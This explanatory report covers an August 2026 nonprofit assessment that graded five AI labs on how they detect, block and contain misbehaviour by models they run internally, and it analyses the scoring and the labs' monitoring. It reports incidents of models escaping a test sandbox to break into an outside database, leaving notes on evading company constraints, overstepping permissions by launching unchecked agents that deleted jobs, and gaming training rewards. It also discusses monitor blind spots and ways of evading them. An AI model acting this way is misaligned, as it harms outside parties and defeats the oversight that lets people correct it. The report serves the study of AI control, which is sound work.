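# The August 2026 Guidelight assessment of how AI labs detect and stop misbehaviour by their own models

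## What did the assessment find, and who carried it out?

In August 2026 the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards graded five American AI companies on how well they keep control of the AI systems they run internally. The grades follow the American school scale, from A (the best) to F (a fail). Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) tied for the highest grade, a C+. Google got a D+, xAI (maker of the chatbot Grok) a D−, and Meta (owner of Facebook) an F.

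The business magazine Fortune reported the result on 20 August. Nolan (2026), in *AI lab's safety systems are falling behind*, wrote that the labs appear comparatively better at recording and reviewing what their models do than at stopping a model that misbehaves. However, none of the five had fully put any of the basic safeguards in place, so even their detection is incomplete. Meta and xAI trailed on most of the criteria. Google had the most detailed plans for future controls but still got a D+.

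Guidelight is a private body with no power to make the companies change anything, and it based its assessment on what they had published, so the assessment is neither an audit nor a regulator's ruling. The grades describe each company's documented safeguards, not the behaviour of any particular AI system.

### Models at work inside the labs

An agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor, a browser or company systems. Once someone sets it a goal, the model chooses a step, uses a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step, and it may continue for hours with nobody watching. A chatbot stops after each answer, and a person can ignore a bad one, but an agent that goes wrong may have deleted files or changed a setting before anyone looks.

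Internal deployment is a lab's use of its own models inside the company, often before or without public release. Some of this use is testing, to learn what a new model can do and how it misbehaves before customers use it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the usual routine, in which evaluators give the model questions or scenarios, developers fix the problems that turn up, and testing repeats until the company decides whether to release the model. If the model is very capable at hacking or biology, the developers might make it decline certain requests from the general public. If it lies or does things nobody assigned to it, they might postpone the release.

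Researchers in the field readily acknowledge that these tests have limits. Alex Mallen, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether a result reveals much about a model outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, added that the problem grows as evaluators move from a single model to a system with tools, and then to several agents working together, because each addition brings new sources of variation. If they are right, a lab cannot rely on predicting how an agent will behave, and also needs controls that operate while the agent is working. Guidelight set out to grade those controls.

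Besides testing unreleased models, labs use them to write code, build tests for other models and help train their successors. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy news outlet Transformer, gives some idea of the scale. Anthropic said in June that Claude had written over 80% of the company's internal code. OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Withdrawing such a model therefore slows a lab's own research, as one OpenAI employee acknowledged after the company withdrew one. The employee took the decision as a good sign for safety, which seems fair, but a lab faces the same slowdown each time it considers withdrawing a model.

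The models used inside a lab may also be less restrained than the ones the public can use. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the released product's guardrails, because a model's refusal reveals little about whether it could have carried out the request. More worryingly, labs may also leave safeguards off in everyday internal use. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two research fellows who have written papers with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, that labs have many times not deployed internal safeguards. Chan and Manning are outsiders, and the claim comes without details of how often this happened or at which labs.

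Testing an unfinished AI model can harm people outside the company that built it. Transformer contrasts this with a hypothetical in which General Motors lets its staff drive souped-up trucks around a closed arena, with engines that cut out beyond the fence. Employees might get hurt, but nobody else would. An AI model has no such barrier unless the lab builds one in software, and the software can have holes. Steven Adler, one of Guidelight's two founders, compared the risk to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people on the ground. He had in mind a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models taking a hacking test got out of their sandbox, the closed computing environment that should have cut them off from real systems, and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools.

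Outsiders could also be harmed in less visible ways. A malicious employee might use an unrestricted model to mount a cyberattack. A thief or a foreign government might obtain a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let them run a copy. In the most extreme case, a capable model might copy itself to a server the lab does not control.

According to Transformer, though, industry insiders tend to worry most that an agent will quietly undermine the research it helps with. It could fudge some numbers, bury an inconvenient result or steer its human colleagues towards a dead end. The lab might then release a successor on the strength of subtly flawed tests, and the finished product would carry the damage to the public. The agent would not need to be hostile. If it seems to need to keep running to finish a task, less oversight and fewer updates would help it finish,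 so it may work towards them just by following its orders too hard. The evidence for this route is thinner than for break-ins. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI model in internal use had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could get free of the company's constraints. Leaving notes is far less serious than sabotaging research, but it gives the insiders' concern some support.

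### Detection, prevention and containment

Suppose a firm gives a new employee a company credit card. The statement lists every purchase, and software flags the odd ones for the finance office. This is detection, and it usually happens after the money has gone. Prevention acts earlier, by requiring a manager's approval for any purchase above a set sum and freezing the card automatically after a burst of suspicious charges. Containment is a procedure, written well in advance, that the firm follows if the finance office concludes that the employee is stealing. It covers which accounts the employee loses, who may still deal with the employee, and when they must leave the building.

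Five of the six practices that Guidelight graded have a counterpart in this story. Logging, which means keeping records of what internal AI systems do, corresponds to the statement. A monitor, which is a system (usually automated) that reviews a model's activity and flags suspicious behaviour, corresponds to the flagging software. Guidelight graded monitor efficacy, which covers how much misbehaviour the monitor catches and whether the lab measures this. In the story, a firm that has never tested its software by planting a fake fraudulent purchase in its own books doesn't know what the software misses.

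On the prevention side, a gated action is a high-risk action that an AI system may take only after a check has approved it. Circuit breaking automatically halts AI activity after a surge of flagged behaviour. A containment plan sets out in writing which permissions a misbehaving model loses, who may still use it and when the lab shuts it off. The remaining practice, third-party review, checks all the others by having an outside body examine a lab's controls and publish the results.

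Detection is less useful for agents than the credit card comparison suggests. An employee buys only a few things a day, so a finance office that reads its alerts the next morning will not lose much. An agent can take a great many steps in that time, and a lab can run many agents at once. Some harms, such as the theft of model weights, are also impossible to reverse. Detection therefore won't prevent harm unless the lab can also stop the agents in time.

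Detection still matters because the other safeguards depend on it. A circuit breaker trips on flags, so it is only as good as the monitor that raises them, and a containment plan is no use until somebody notices that the model is working against its controls. But strong detection does not supply those other safeguards, which is why the imbalance in Guidelight's result is important.

Nolan reports that all five companies did worst on prevention and containment. Guidelight's researchers concluded that a misbehaving model might disable current controls, and that a blitz of attacks by AI systems might overwhelm them. They also found little public evidence that most of the labs have detailed, tested plans for containing a serious incident.

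Research on the subject has a similar gap. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, observes that there is extensive work on prevention and on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), but very little on what to do once a system has begun to operate outside human control. Gruetzemacher's framework has one part for response (containing the system and neutralising the threat) and another for resilience (reducing the risk of catastrophe). It also sorts incidents into three classes of severity, so that the reaction can be proportionate. Gruetzemacher has a reason to stress the gap, since the framework is meant to fill it. Still, if researchers have written little about containment, it would not be surprising if the labs had few worked-out plans.

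Gruetzemacher starts from a later and worse situation than Guidelight does. As Guidelight uses the term, a containment plan should take effect while the lab can still revoke the model's permissions, before people permanently lose control of it.

### Guidelight and its founders

Page Hedley and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI, launched Guidelight in May 2026, three months before the assessment came out. The organisation develops and publishes standards for what companies should have in place to control powerful AI models they run internally. Grading companies by name follows naturally from that work, but it also gives Guidelight a mild interest in the results, since poor grades strengthen the case for having standards.

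Guidelight says its policy is to refuse money from AI companies. This has some value because, as NPR found, outside evaluators face an imbalance of power with the companies they assess, and potential conflicts of interest. An evaluator who needs a lab's permission to test a model has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab. Guidelight needed no permission because it worked from public documents, but it could see only what the companies had chosen to publish. The funding policy does not cover Adler's own equity in OpenAI.

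Nolan introduces Guidelight as the creation of "former OpenAI safety chief Steven Adler", which leaves out Hedley and gives Adler a more senior role than the record supports. The magazine's earlier coverage was more accurate. When Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI late the previous year, Fortune (2025) called him a safety researcher and, citing his LinkedIn profile, "an AI safety lead" who had worked on product launches and more speculative long-term systems.

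Other descriptions of Adler agree with that one. His forum profile, under the name sjadler, reads "former safety researcher & TPM at OpenAI, 2020-24" (TPM normally stands for technical program manager). The biography on Roots of Progress Institute's *Steven Adler* page says he spent four years at OpenAI and led teams such as dangerous capability evaluations, which tests whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Lawfare's *Steven Adler* page highlights the same role.

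The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *OpenAI's Identity Crisis* divides Adler's time at OpenAI into four stages: product safety, including the release of GPT-4; dangerous capability evaluations; ways to prove that an online account belongs to a real person; and readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. The *Steven Adler* page from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, lists the work on proving personhood as the most recent, so the sources differ slightly on what Adler worked on last. None of the sources describes Adler as head of safety for all of OpenAI, but "former safety team lead" would have been accurate.

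The difference affects how much credibility Adler's background gives the grades. Adler's experience is relevant, since MATS mentions practical knowledge of what useful monitoring takes, which is close to the assessment's subject. But "safety chief" suggests someone with inside knowledge of OpenAI's current controls, and Adler had left well over a year and a half before the grades appeared.

Adler also had firm opinions before the assessment. In the resignation post, Adler called the race to build AGI "a very risky gamble" and said that no lab had a solution to alignment. In August Adler told Nolan that the companies' approaches were widely known to be too weak and that a tragedy was predictable unless they took prevention seriously. Readers may reasonably want to check the harsher grades for this reason, and they can, because the company documents behind them are public.

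## How were the grades worked out, and do they support the headline?

The assessment covers six practices that Guidelight's Control standard treats as priorities, according to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian summary of a report by the technology news site TechCrunch. The six are logging, monitor efficacy, gated actions (which need approval first), circuit breaking (an automatic halt), third-party review and a containment plan.

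Guidelight scored each company from 0 to 5 on each practice, and no company got more than 3 on anything. OpenAI got a 3 for containment. According to Assodigitale, OpenAI had paused or stopped work several times after security incidents and had described the steps it required before restarting. However, outsiders could find no formal plan for future incidents. A company can evidently earn a 3 for showing part of a practice in action, without publishing the document that the practice requires. A 0 does not prove that a company lacks the safeguard, because Guidelight could score only what was public.

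### From documents to letters

Guidelight considered evidence that was public by 18 August 2026, two days before Fortune's story. Two staff members scored the companies independently, and a third person settled their disagreements. Guidelight also invited the companies to correct errors.

Independent scoring is useful because company policies leave a lot open to interpretation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an earlier assessment of the labs' safety policies, found that most of them use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions such as pausing development. Two careful people could easily disagree about how much credit a company deserves for saying that it may consider a pause, and scoring separately reveals such disagreements. It is less effective at removing a bias that both scorers share, and both worked for the organisation that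 wrote the standard. Inviting corrections helps a little, since a company has an incentive to point out documents that the scorers missed.

Guidelight then averaged each company's six scores, weighting every practice equally. OpenAI's scores, for example, add up to 15 (3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 3), for an average of 2.50. Press coverage of the assessment implies the following scores for all five companies.

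| Company | Logging | Monitor efficacy | Gated actions | Circuit breaking | Third-party review | Containment plan | Average | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.50 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.50 | C+ |
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 | D+ |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | D− |
| Meta | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | F |

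Guidelight's own publication is the authority on these numbers and the best place to check any single score. Two checks support the numbers given here. The averages fit the five published grades, and Assodigitale also reports that OpenAI came top on containment with 3 out of 5, while Anthropic and Meta came last. Neither check would reveal two scores swapped within a company's row, because the average would stay the same. The overall averages are therefore somewhat more reliable than comparisons between practices.

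The table also explains why two press reports ranked the companies differently. Fortune had Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place, whereas an Italian summary by Assodigitale put OpenAI first and Anthropic joint last. Both are right, because Assodigitale ranked the companies on containment alone.

Guidelight seems to have turned averages into letters using the American grade-point system, which gives each letter a number. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which also grades AI companies, uses the same system: an A+ is 4.3, an A is 4.0, an A− is 3.7, a B+ is 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. On the usual scale, a C+ is 2.3, a D+ is 1.3 and a D− is 0.7. Rounding each average down to the next grade point gives all five of Guidelight's letters. Rounding to the nearest grade point would give Meta a D− instead of an F, because its 0.67 would become 0.7.

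This conversion makes the letter grades look better than the scores. A company that gets half the marks earns a C+, whereas an American school would normally fail a pupil with half marks. Grade points stop at 4.3 while Guidelight's scores go up to 5, so a company could get an A+ without a perfect score.

Some of the letter grades are also more sensitive to small scoring changes than others. A one-point change on a single practice moves a company's average by 0.17. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would keep their letters after such a change in either direction, but Meta would rise to a D− with one more point, and xAI would fall to an F with one fewer. Because each score involves so much judgement, it would be unwise to read much into the difference between xAI's grade and Meta's.

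### What equal weighting does

With six equal weights, anybody can check the sums. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* used 65 weighted criteria. Assessors can give some safeguards more weight because they matter more, but then have to defend each weight.

Weighting the six practices equally is also a choice. Two of them concern detection, two concern prevention and one concerns containment, so a company's containment plan counts half as much as its detection. Counting containment twice would give the three areas equal weight and break the tie at the top. OpenAI's total would rise from 15 to 18, and its average over seven scores would be 2.57. Anthropic scored 0 on containment, so its total would stay at 15 and its average would fall to 2.14, a C.

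The next table shows this and some other ways of weighting the same scores.

| Weighting | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six practices equal | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Containment counted twice | 2.14 | 2.57 | 1.57 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Both detection practices counted twice | 2.63 | 2.63 | 1.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Both prevention practices counted twice | 2.63 | 2.38 | 1.38 | 1.13 | 0.50 |
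| Third-party review left out | 2.40 | 2.60 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

If detection counted twice, Meta would move above xAI and the two would swap grades. If prevention counted twice, Anthropic would move ahead of OpenAI, and xAI would rise to a D. Third-party review could arguably be left out, since an outside report doesn't itself stop a model from doing anything. That would lower Meta's score the most, because two of its four points came from third-party review.

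It is hard to say which weighting is best. Containment arguably deserves more weight because a lab falls back on it when the other safeguards have failed, but there is also a case for giving detection more weight, because every other safeguard relies on it. Anthropic and OpenAI have different strengths that happen to add up to the same number, and another reasonable weighting could separate them, so the tie doesn't show that their safeguards are equally good.

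Some of the ranking holds whatever the weights. OpenAI did at least as well as Google, xAI and Meta on all six practices, so no weighting could put it below any of them. Google likewise did at least as well as Meta on all six. Anthropic's lead over Google does depend on the weights, because Google did better on containment, but Google would draw level only if containment counted four times as much as each other practice.

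A deeper objection to any average is that it lets a strong practice make up for a missing one, and in an emergency it may not. Anthropic's staff can't learn from excellent logs whose access to cut off first. Similarly, xAI scored 2 for circuit breaking but 0 for the monitoring that should trigger it. If each company were judged by its lowest score, OpenAI would come first with 2, Google second with 1, and Anthropic, xAI and Meta would tie on 0. That would be harsh, especially when a 0 may only mean that a company has published nothing, but it is closer to how the safeguards work, since each one depends on others.

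### Do the labs detect misbehaviour better than they stop it?

The headline compares practices, so the overall grades can't confirm or refute it. The table below groups the scores by what each safeguard does. Detection is the average of logging and monitor efficacy, and prevention is the average of gated actions and circuit breaking. The last column averages the scores for the three practices that could stop a model: gated actions, circuit breaking and the containment plan.

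| | Detection | Prevention | Containment | Prevention and containment together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Google | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Meta | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All five | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI only | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Across the five companies, detection earned 17 points out of a possible 50 and prevention earned 16, so one more prevention point for one company would have closed the gap. The median, which is the score of the company in the middle, was higher for prevention (2.0) than for detection (1.5). These numbers don't support the claim that the labs as a group are better at spotting misbehaviour than at blocking it.

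xAI is largely responsible for this. It scored 0 on both detection practices and 2 on both prevention practices, the reverse of what the headline would suggest. Without xAI, the other four average 2.1 on detection and 1.5 on prevention, which is a noticeable difference. Someone who mainly wants to know about the labs with the better-documented controls could reasonably set xAI aside, but the headline was about all five.

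Containment is further behind, averaging 1.2, but that average comes from only five scores, and Anthropic's 0 lowers it considerably. The other four companies average 1.5 on containment and 1.4 on detection, so this gap also disappears without Anthropic.

The average scores for Anthropic and OpenAI fall from detection (3.0) to prevention (2.5) to containment (1.5), but neither company's own scores follow that pattern. Anthropic scored 3 on both detection and prevention, and 0 on containment. OpenAI scored 3 on detection, 2 on prevention and 3 on containment.

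The grades support the headline better if "stopping" a model covers both blocking its actions and containing it afterwards, which is probably how most people would understand the word. Four of the five companies then score higher on detection than on stopping, as the first and last columns of the table show, though Google's margin is slight. xAI is again the exception. So the headline is right that most of the labs are better at detection, but the gap is modest, at 1.7 for detection against 1.5 for stopping on a scale that goes up to 5.

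Nolan makes a stronger claim in Fortune, that all five companies did worst on prevention and containment. The scores don't support this claim if it describes each company separately. Only Meta got its own lowest scores in both areas. xAI's best scores were for prevention, and Google's containment score was among its highest.

OpenAI's containment score also shows how much these gaps depend on what companies disclose. Assodigitale reports that Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist, linked the company's improved score to the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI gave more detail afterwards about how it isolates misbehaving models. If OpenAI had scored 0 for containment, as Anthropic did, the five companies' average containment score would have been 0.6 instead of 1.2, and the headline would have looked much stronger. OpenAI's own average would have been 2.0, leaving Anthropic alone in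 first place.

Comparing companies on logging is fairly safe, since Guidelight applied the same criterion to all of them, but comparing logging scores with containment scores is riskier because it assumes that a 2 is equally hard to earn on both. A company may be happy to describe its logs but keep its emergency plans private, which would lower its containment score even if the two safeguards were equally good.

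The scores are clearly low, but the differences between them are much less clear. Of the thirty scores, seven were 0 and none was above 3. Even for detection, supposedly the labs' stronger side, the five companies earned a total of 17 points, about a third of those available. Anthropic and OpenAI together earned 12 of the 17, and xAI earned none.

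## How well do the labs detect misbehaviour by their own models?

Even Anthropic and OpenAI scored only 3 out of 5 on each of the two detection practices. Following one bad action through a lab's systems helps show what might be missing.

Suppose an agent deletes a file that it had no permission to touch. The lab's software first has to record the deletion, preferably along with the agent's instructions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote out before acting. A monitor, which at Anthropic is itself a Claude model, then reads the record and flags anything that looks wrong. A person has to read the flag and decide whether it matters. Any of these steps can fail, and the lab has to measure separately how often they do, because a deletion that the monitor missed does not appear among the flags.

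### Catch rates and false alarms

A hypothetical lab's agents take 10 million actions a week, of which 100 are real misbehaviour, though nobody at the lab knows there are 100. The monitor scans every action and flags 60 of the 100. Staff who read the flags can confirm those 60, but they can't tell whether the monitor missed 40 others or 4,000.

To estimate a monitor's catch rate, a lab needs cases it already knows are misbehaviour. It could stage 200, mix the records in with ordinary ones and count how many the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 120, its catch rate is about 60%, give or take 7 percentage points, and the 60 confirmed cases were probably out of about 100 real ones. This only works if the staged cases resemble the real ones. A monitor that catches clumsy sabotage may miss subtle sabotage, and staff can stage only what they have thought of.

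False alarms also make real cases harder to find. If the monitor wrongly flags just 1 in every 1,000 harmless actions, 10 million actions a week would produce about 10,000 false alarms on top of the 60 real cases. At five minutes per flag, the lab would need 21 people reading flags full time, and only about 1 flag in 170 would point to a real case. If the lab could read only 50 randomly chosen flags a week, it would come across a real case about once every three weeks.

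A 2026 search by Anthropic had a similar imbalance on a much larger scale. After learning that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) for signs of internet access. The first automated scan flagged 9.2 million, or just under 2%. At one minute each, a person would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work to review them, so Anthropic had Claude do it instead.

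The search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. That is encouraging, but four cases are too few to establish a catch rate. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. An earlier search had missed one of them because it didn't include the relevant transcripts.

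### What Anthropic records and reviews

On 14 August 2026, four days before Guidelight's cut-off, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page account of the dangers its models pose and its safeguards against them. The scorers could therefore consider it. Two commentaries, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) and the blogger thezvi's longer *Anthropic Risk Report*, give matching figures for how much internal activity the company's monitors review.

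The two main monitors both work after the model has acted. One reads only the model's output, including its reasoning. The other also reads the prompt (the instructions and other material the model received), which makes it easier to tell whether the user wanted an action.

| Internal activity | What the monitor reads | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
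| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Potentially impactful actions in the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Any other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags. Even so, these figures cover most internal users, not all of them.

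A 25% sample is better than it sounds, because misbehaviour often takes more than one action. If an episode of misbehaviour involves ten actions and the lab samples each action independently, a 25% sample will include at least one of them about 94% of the time, compared with about 2% for a 0.2% sample. Anthropic therefore has a good chance of at least looking at misbehaviour by its most common coding agents, but very little chance in some of its other traffic.

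The monitors check for serious departures from what the user wanted, deception, sabotage of the task, and attempts to weaken security or escape observation. They also check for anything that could contribute to the eight routes to catastrophe in the Risk Report, such as a model copying itself out of the company. A second stage filters out common false alarms and summarises the most worrying cases. Researchers read the records of about 50 of these agent runs a week and escalate any that need it.

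According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring has gaps, that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of them, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. Anthropic left the specifics out of the public version. It also asked several of its models to guess the most important weaknesses, and none of them mentioned these. This is only mildly reassuring, since a model working against its controls might not reveal what it knew.

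Failing to log an agent's actions can be worse than failing to monitor them, because it leaves nothing to check later. ai.rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was neither logging nor monitoring this employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it cannot confirm this without logs.

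Anthropic could investigate another failure afterwards because it had kept transcripts. For eleven months, a setting switched off the filters for dangerous biology requests on traffic from about 50,000 outside contractors who give feedback on Claude's answers. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged. The risk was misuse by people rather than misbehaviour by a model. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

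### How much do Anthropic's monitors miss?

Anthropic has tested how much misbehaviour its monitors catch. In thezvi's view, the first stage of monitoring did very well. The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real misbehaviour that the first stage had caught.

In the invented lab, a filter like this would reduce the 10,000 weekly false alarms to about 54, which a small team could easily read. But if it kept only 40% of the real cases, 24 would reach a person instead of 60. If the lab also monitored only a quarter of its agents' activity, just 6 of the original 100 would. A lab that quoted only its first monitor's 60% catch rate would greatly overstate how many cases reach a person.

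Catching 6% could still be enough if a model misbehaved repeatedly, because the chance of catching at least one of 50 separate attempts would be about 95%. According to thezvi's summary of the Risk Report, Anthropic similarly argues that a model would have to think about a catastrophic scheme so much that the monitors would catch it at least once.

The argument works only if the misses are close to random. A monitor that can't detect a particular kind of misbehaviour will miss it however often the model tries. thezvi worries that the second-stage filter may have this problem, and doubts that dangerous intentions would look different from the minor misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. Anthropic's case relies heavily on the claim that its current models are bad at acting covertly, and the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong.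 The claim seems plausible for now, but much of the evidence comes from tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

Training can also weaken a monitor. A model that gets a lower reward when its written reasoning looks bad may learn to write more innocent reasoning without behaving any better. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. It traced the problem to several misconfigurations and added technical safeguards against a repeat. It's hard to know how much harm this did, because any reasoning damaged in this way would look fine.

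Companies also publish monitoring results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. These results show how much misbehaviour the monitors found, but not what share of the total they caught. According to hugobowne's summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's monitoring found Claude Mythos Preview circumventing restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its outputs, and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 2 in a million. The true rates would be about 1.7 times as high if the monitors caught 60% of the misbehaviour, and about 17 times as high if they caught 6%.

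Labs have no agreed way to make these measurements yet. In a March 2026 report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology described best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as nascent (NIST, 2026). The report focused on commercial and government systems, but labs that monitor their own agents face much the same problem. Two labs could both report a 60% catch rate but differ widely in how well they detect misbehaviour, if one used harder staged cases than the other.

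Anthropic's two 3s seem reasonable. It logs most internal use and has tested its monitors, but some agents on sensitive systems have run without any record, and the filter that keeps human review manageable discards many real cases.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI also got 3 for both practices. In late 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) listed four measures that OpenAI had described as possibilities. Two are forms of detection. A monitor would supervise an agent's actions, and automated systems would later review a log of every action, kept in a database that nobody can edit. An uneditable log makes sense for agents with wide access to company systems, since a record is of little use if the agent can change it. The other two measures were human approval of an agent's actions and reasoning that people can read and trust.

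A list of possible measures would hardly deserve a 3, so OpenAI's scores presumably reflect what it disclosed later about measures in use.

Google scored 2 for logging and 1 for monitor efficacy. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute described Google's plan as an early sketch without technical details. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, proposed to detect when a model's reasoning becomes good enough to undermine human control. Detecting that ability is a useful warning that stronger safeguards are due, but Google would still need monitors to notice when an agent actually misbehaves, and a measured catch rate to know how often they succeed.

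Meta scored 1 for each practice and xAI scored 0 for both. xAI probably keeps some logs, because software companies routinely record activity on their systems to fix faults. However, ordinary logs may not include an agent's instructions or reasoning, and somebody has to review them. thezvi recalls Elon Musk, who runs xAI, saying that the company has no safety department because everyone is responsible for safety. If so, it is unclear whose job it would be to read a monitor's flags.

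### Reviewing in time to intervene

Guidelight's detection scores cover both monitoring that catches misbehaviour while the agent is still working and monitoring that finds it afterwards, perhaps a week later. Most of the Anthropic monitoring described so far is the slower kind. It can help a lab repair the damage, retrain the model or tighten its permissions, but it can't stop the original action. The figure of 50 cases a week also doesn't measure how soon somebody reads a serious flag.

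Anthropic was slower still with its safety tests. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished. This is partly why it discovered some of the summer's incidents so late.

Anthropic has since added a faster monitor for tests of its models. When a model tries to break out of its sandbox or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar monitor for some of its training, with changes meant to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. In an April risk update, the company had said it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. By the end of August, it had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its leading models. Anthropic announced these changes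 too late for Guidelight to count them.

Monitoring everything in real time is harder than reviewing it later. In a later review, flags can go through a second filter, and a false alarm wastes a few minutes of someone's day. A real-time monitor has to assess each action before it goes ahead, and if every flag ends the task, a false alarm destroys an agent's work. In the invented lab, 10,000 false alarms a week could mean 10,000 interrupted tasks, and staff would soon want to turn the monitor off. It therefore makes sense to start with a few clear danger signs, as Anthropic did with escape attempts and unexpected internet access. Subtler misbehaviour, such as quietly skewing the results of an experiment, is much harder to recognise from a single action.

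Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about its training environments, the practice tasks from which a model learns. Automated monitors flagged environments where models could earn rewards by cheating, and a person had to review each flag. Because reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing flags. By spring 2026, the company was also creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged over 10% of those in use for problems such as cheating and broken tasks.

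## What can the labs do once a model misbehaves?

A lab can block a dangerous action before an agent takes it, halt agents after repeated flags, or restrict what a model may do throughout the company. Guidelight graded these practices under the names "gated actions", "circuit breaking" and "containment plan".

On 16 October 2026, two months after the grades were published, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises them. The practices could not have affected any company's score, but they describe in some detail how to stop an agent and when to restart it.

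### Approval before a risky action

To gate actions fully, a lab would first list those that could do lasting damage, such as copying model weights, changing access permissions, deleting shared data or sending files outside the company. Software would then hold each one until a person or an automated check approved it. The gate would need to cover every internal agent, and neither the agent nor a hurried employee should be able to switch it off. The Anthropic agent that started other agents with their permission checks turned off shows why an optional gate isn't enough.

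The three agencies also recommend reducing the number of decisions that reach the gate by giving each agent only the access its task requires and letting it connect only to approved network addresses. If an agent has no route to the model weights, for example, no one has to refuse its request for them.

Gating can take a lot of staff time and slow agents down. If 1 in 100 of the invented lab's 10 million weekly actions needed approval, at one minute each, the lab would need about 42 people approving requests full time. An agent that reached a gate at midnight might wait until morning. People who approve hundreds of similar requests a day also tend to stop reading them. Automated approval is much faster, but like any monitor, it will let some bad actions through and block some good ones.

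A lab can also approve every step and still get a bad outcome. An employee might make reasonable requests for a van, a warehouse key and a weekend shift, then use them to empty the warehouse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem with a model the company had built to work alone for very long periods. Its steps could each look acceptable but add up to something nobody would have approved, so OpenAI added a monitor that checks the whole course of a task.

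Anthropic scored highest on gated actions, with a 3. In its April 2026 risk document, it lists several "blocking interventions", including sandboxes, AI-assisted review of proposed code changes, and automated filters that block actions during internal use. Code review is a sensible place for a gate at a company where Claude writes most of the code, but the gate would be weaker if the reviewing model had the same blind spots as the model that wrote the change.

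OpenAI scored 2. On the day of Guidelight's cut-off, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The paper describes stronger barriers between OpenAI's research systems and the internet, and fewer standing privileges (access that stays open whether or not a task needs it). OpenAI had only started to put some of these requirements in place.

### Halting agents automatically

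A circuit breaker is meant for a series of bad actions or for many agents misbehaving at once. A complete one would count flags as they arrive, halt the agents involved when the count passed a set limit, and keep them halted until someone had investigated. It would also have to work when the monitor fails, so the agencies recommend shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity by an agent.

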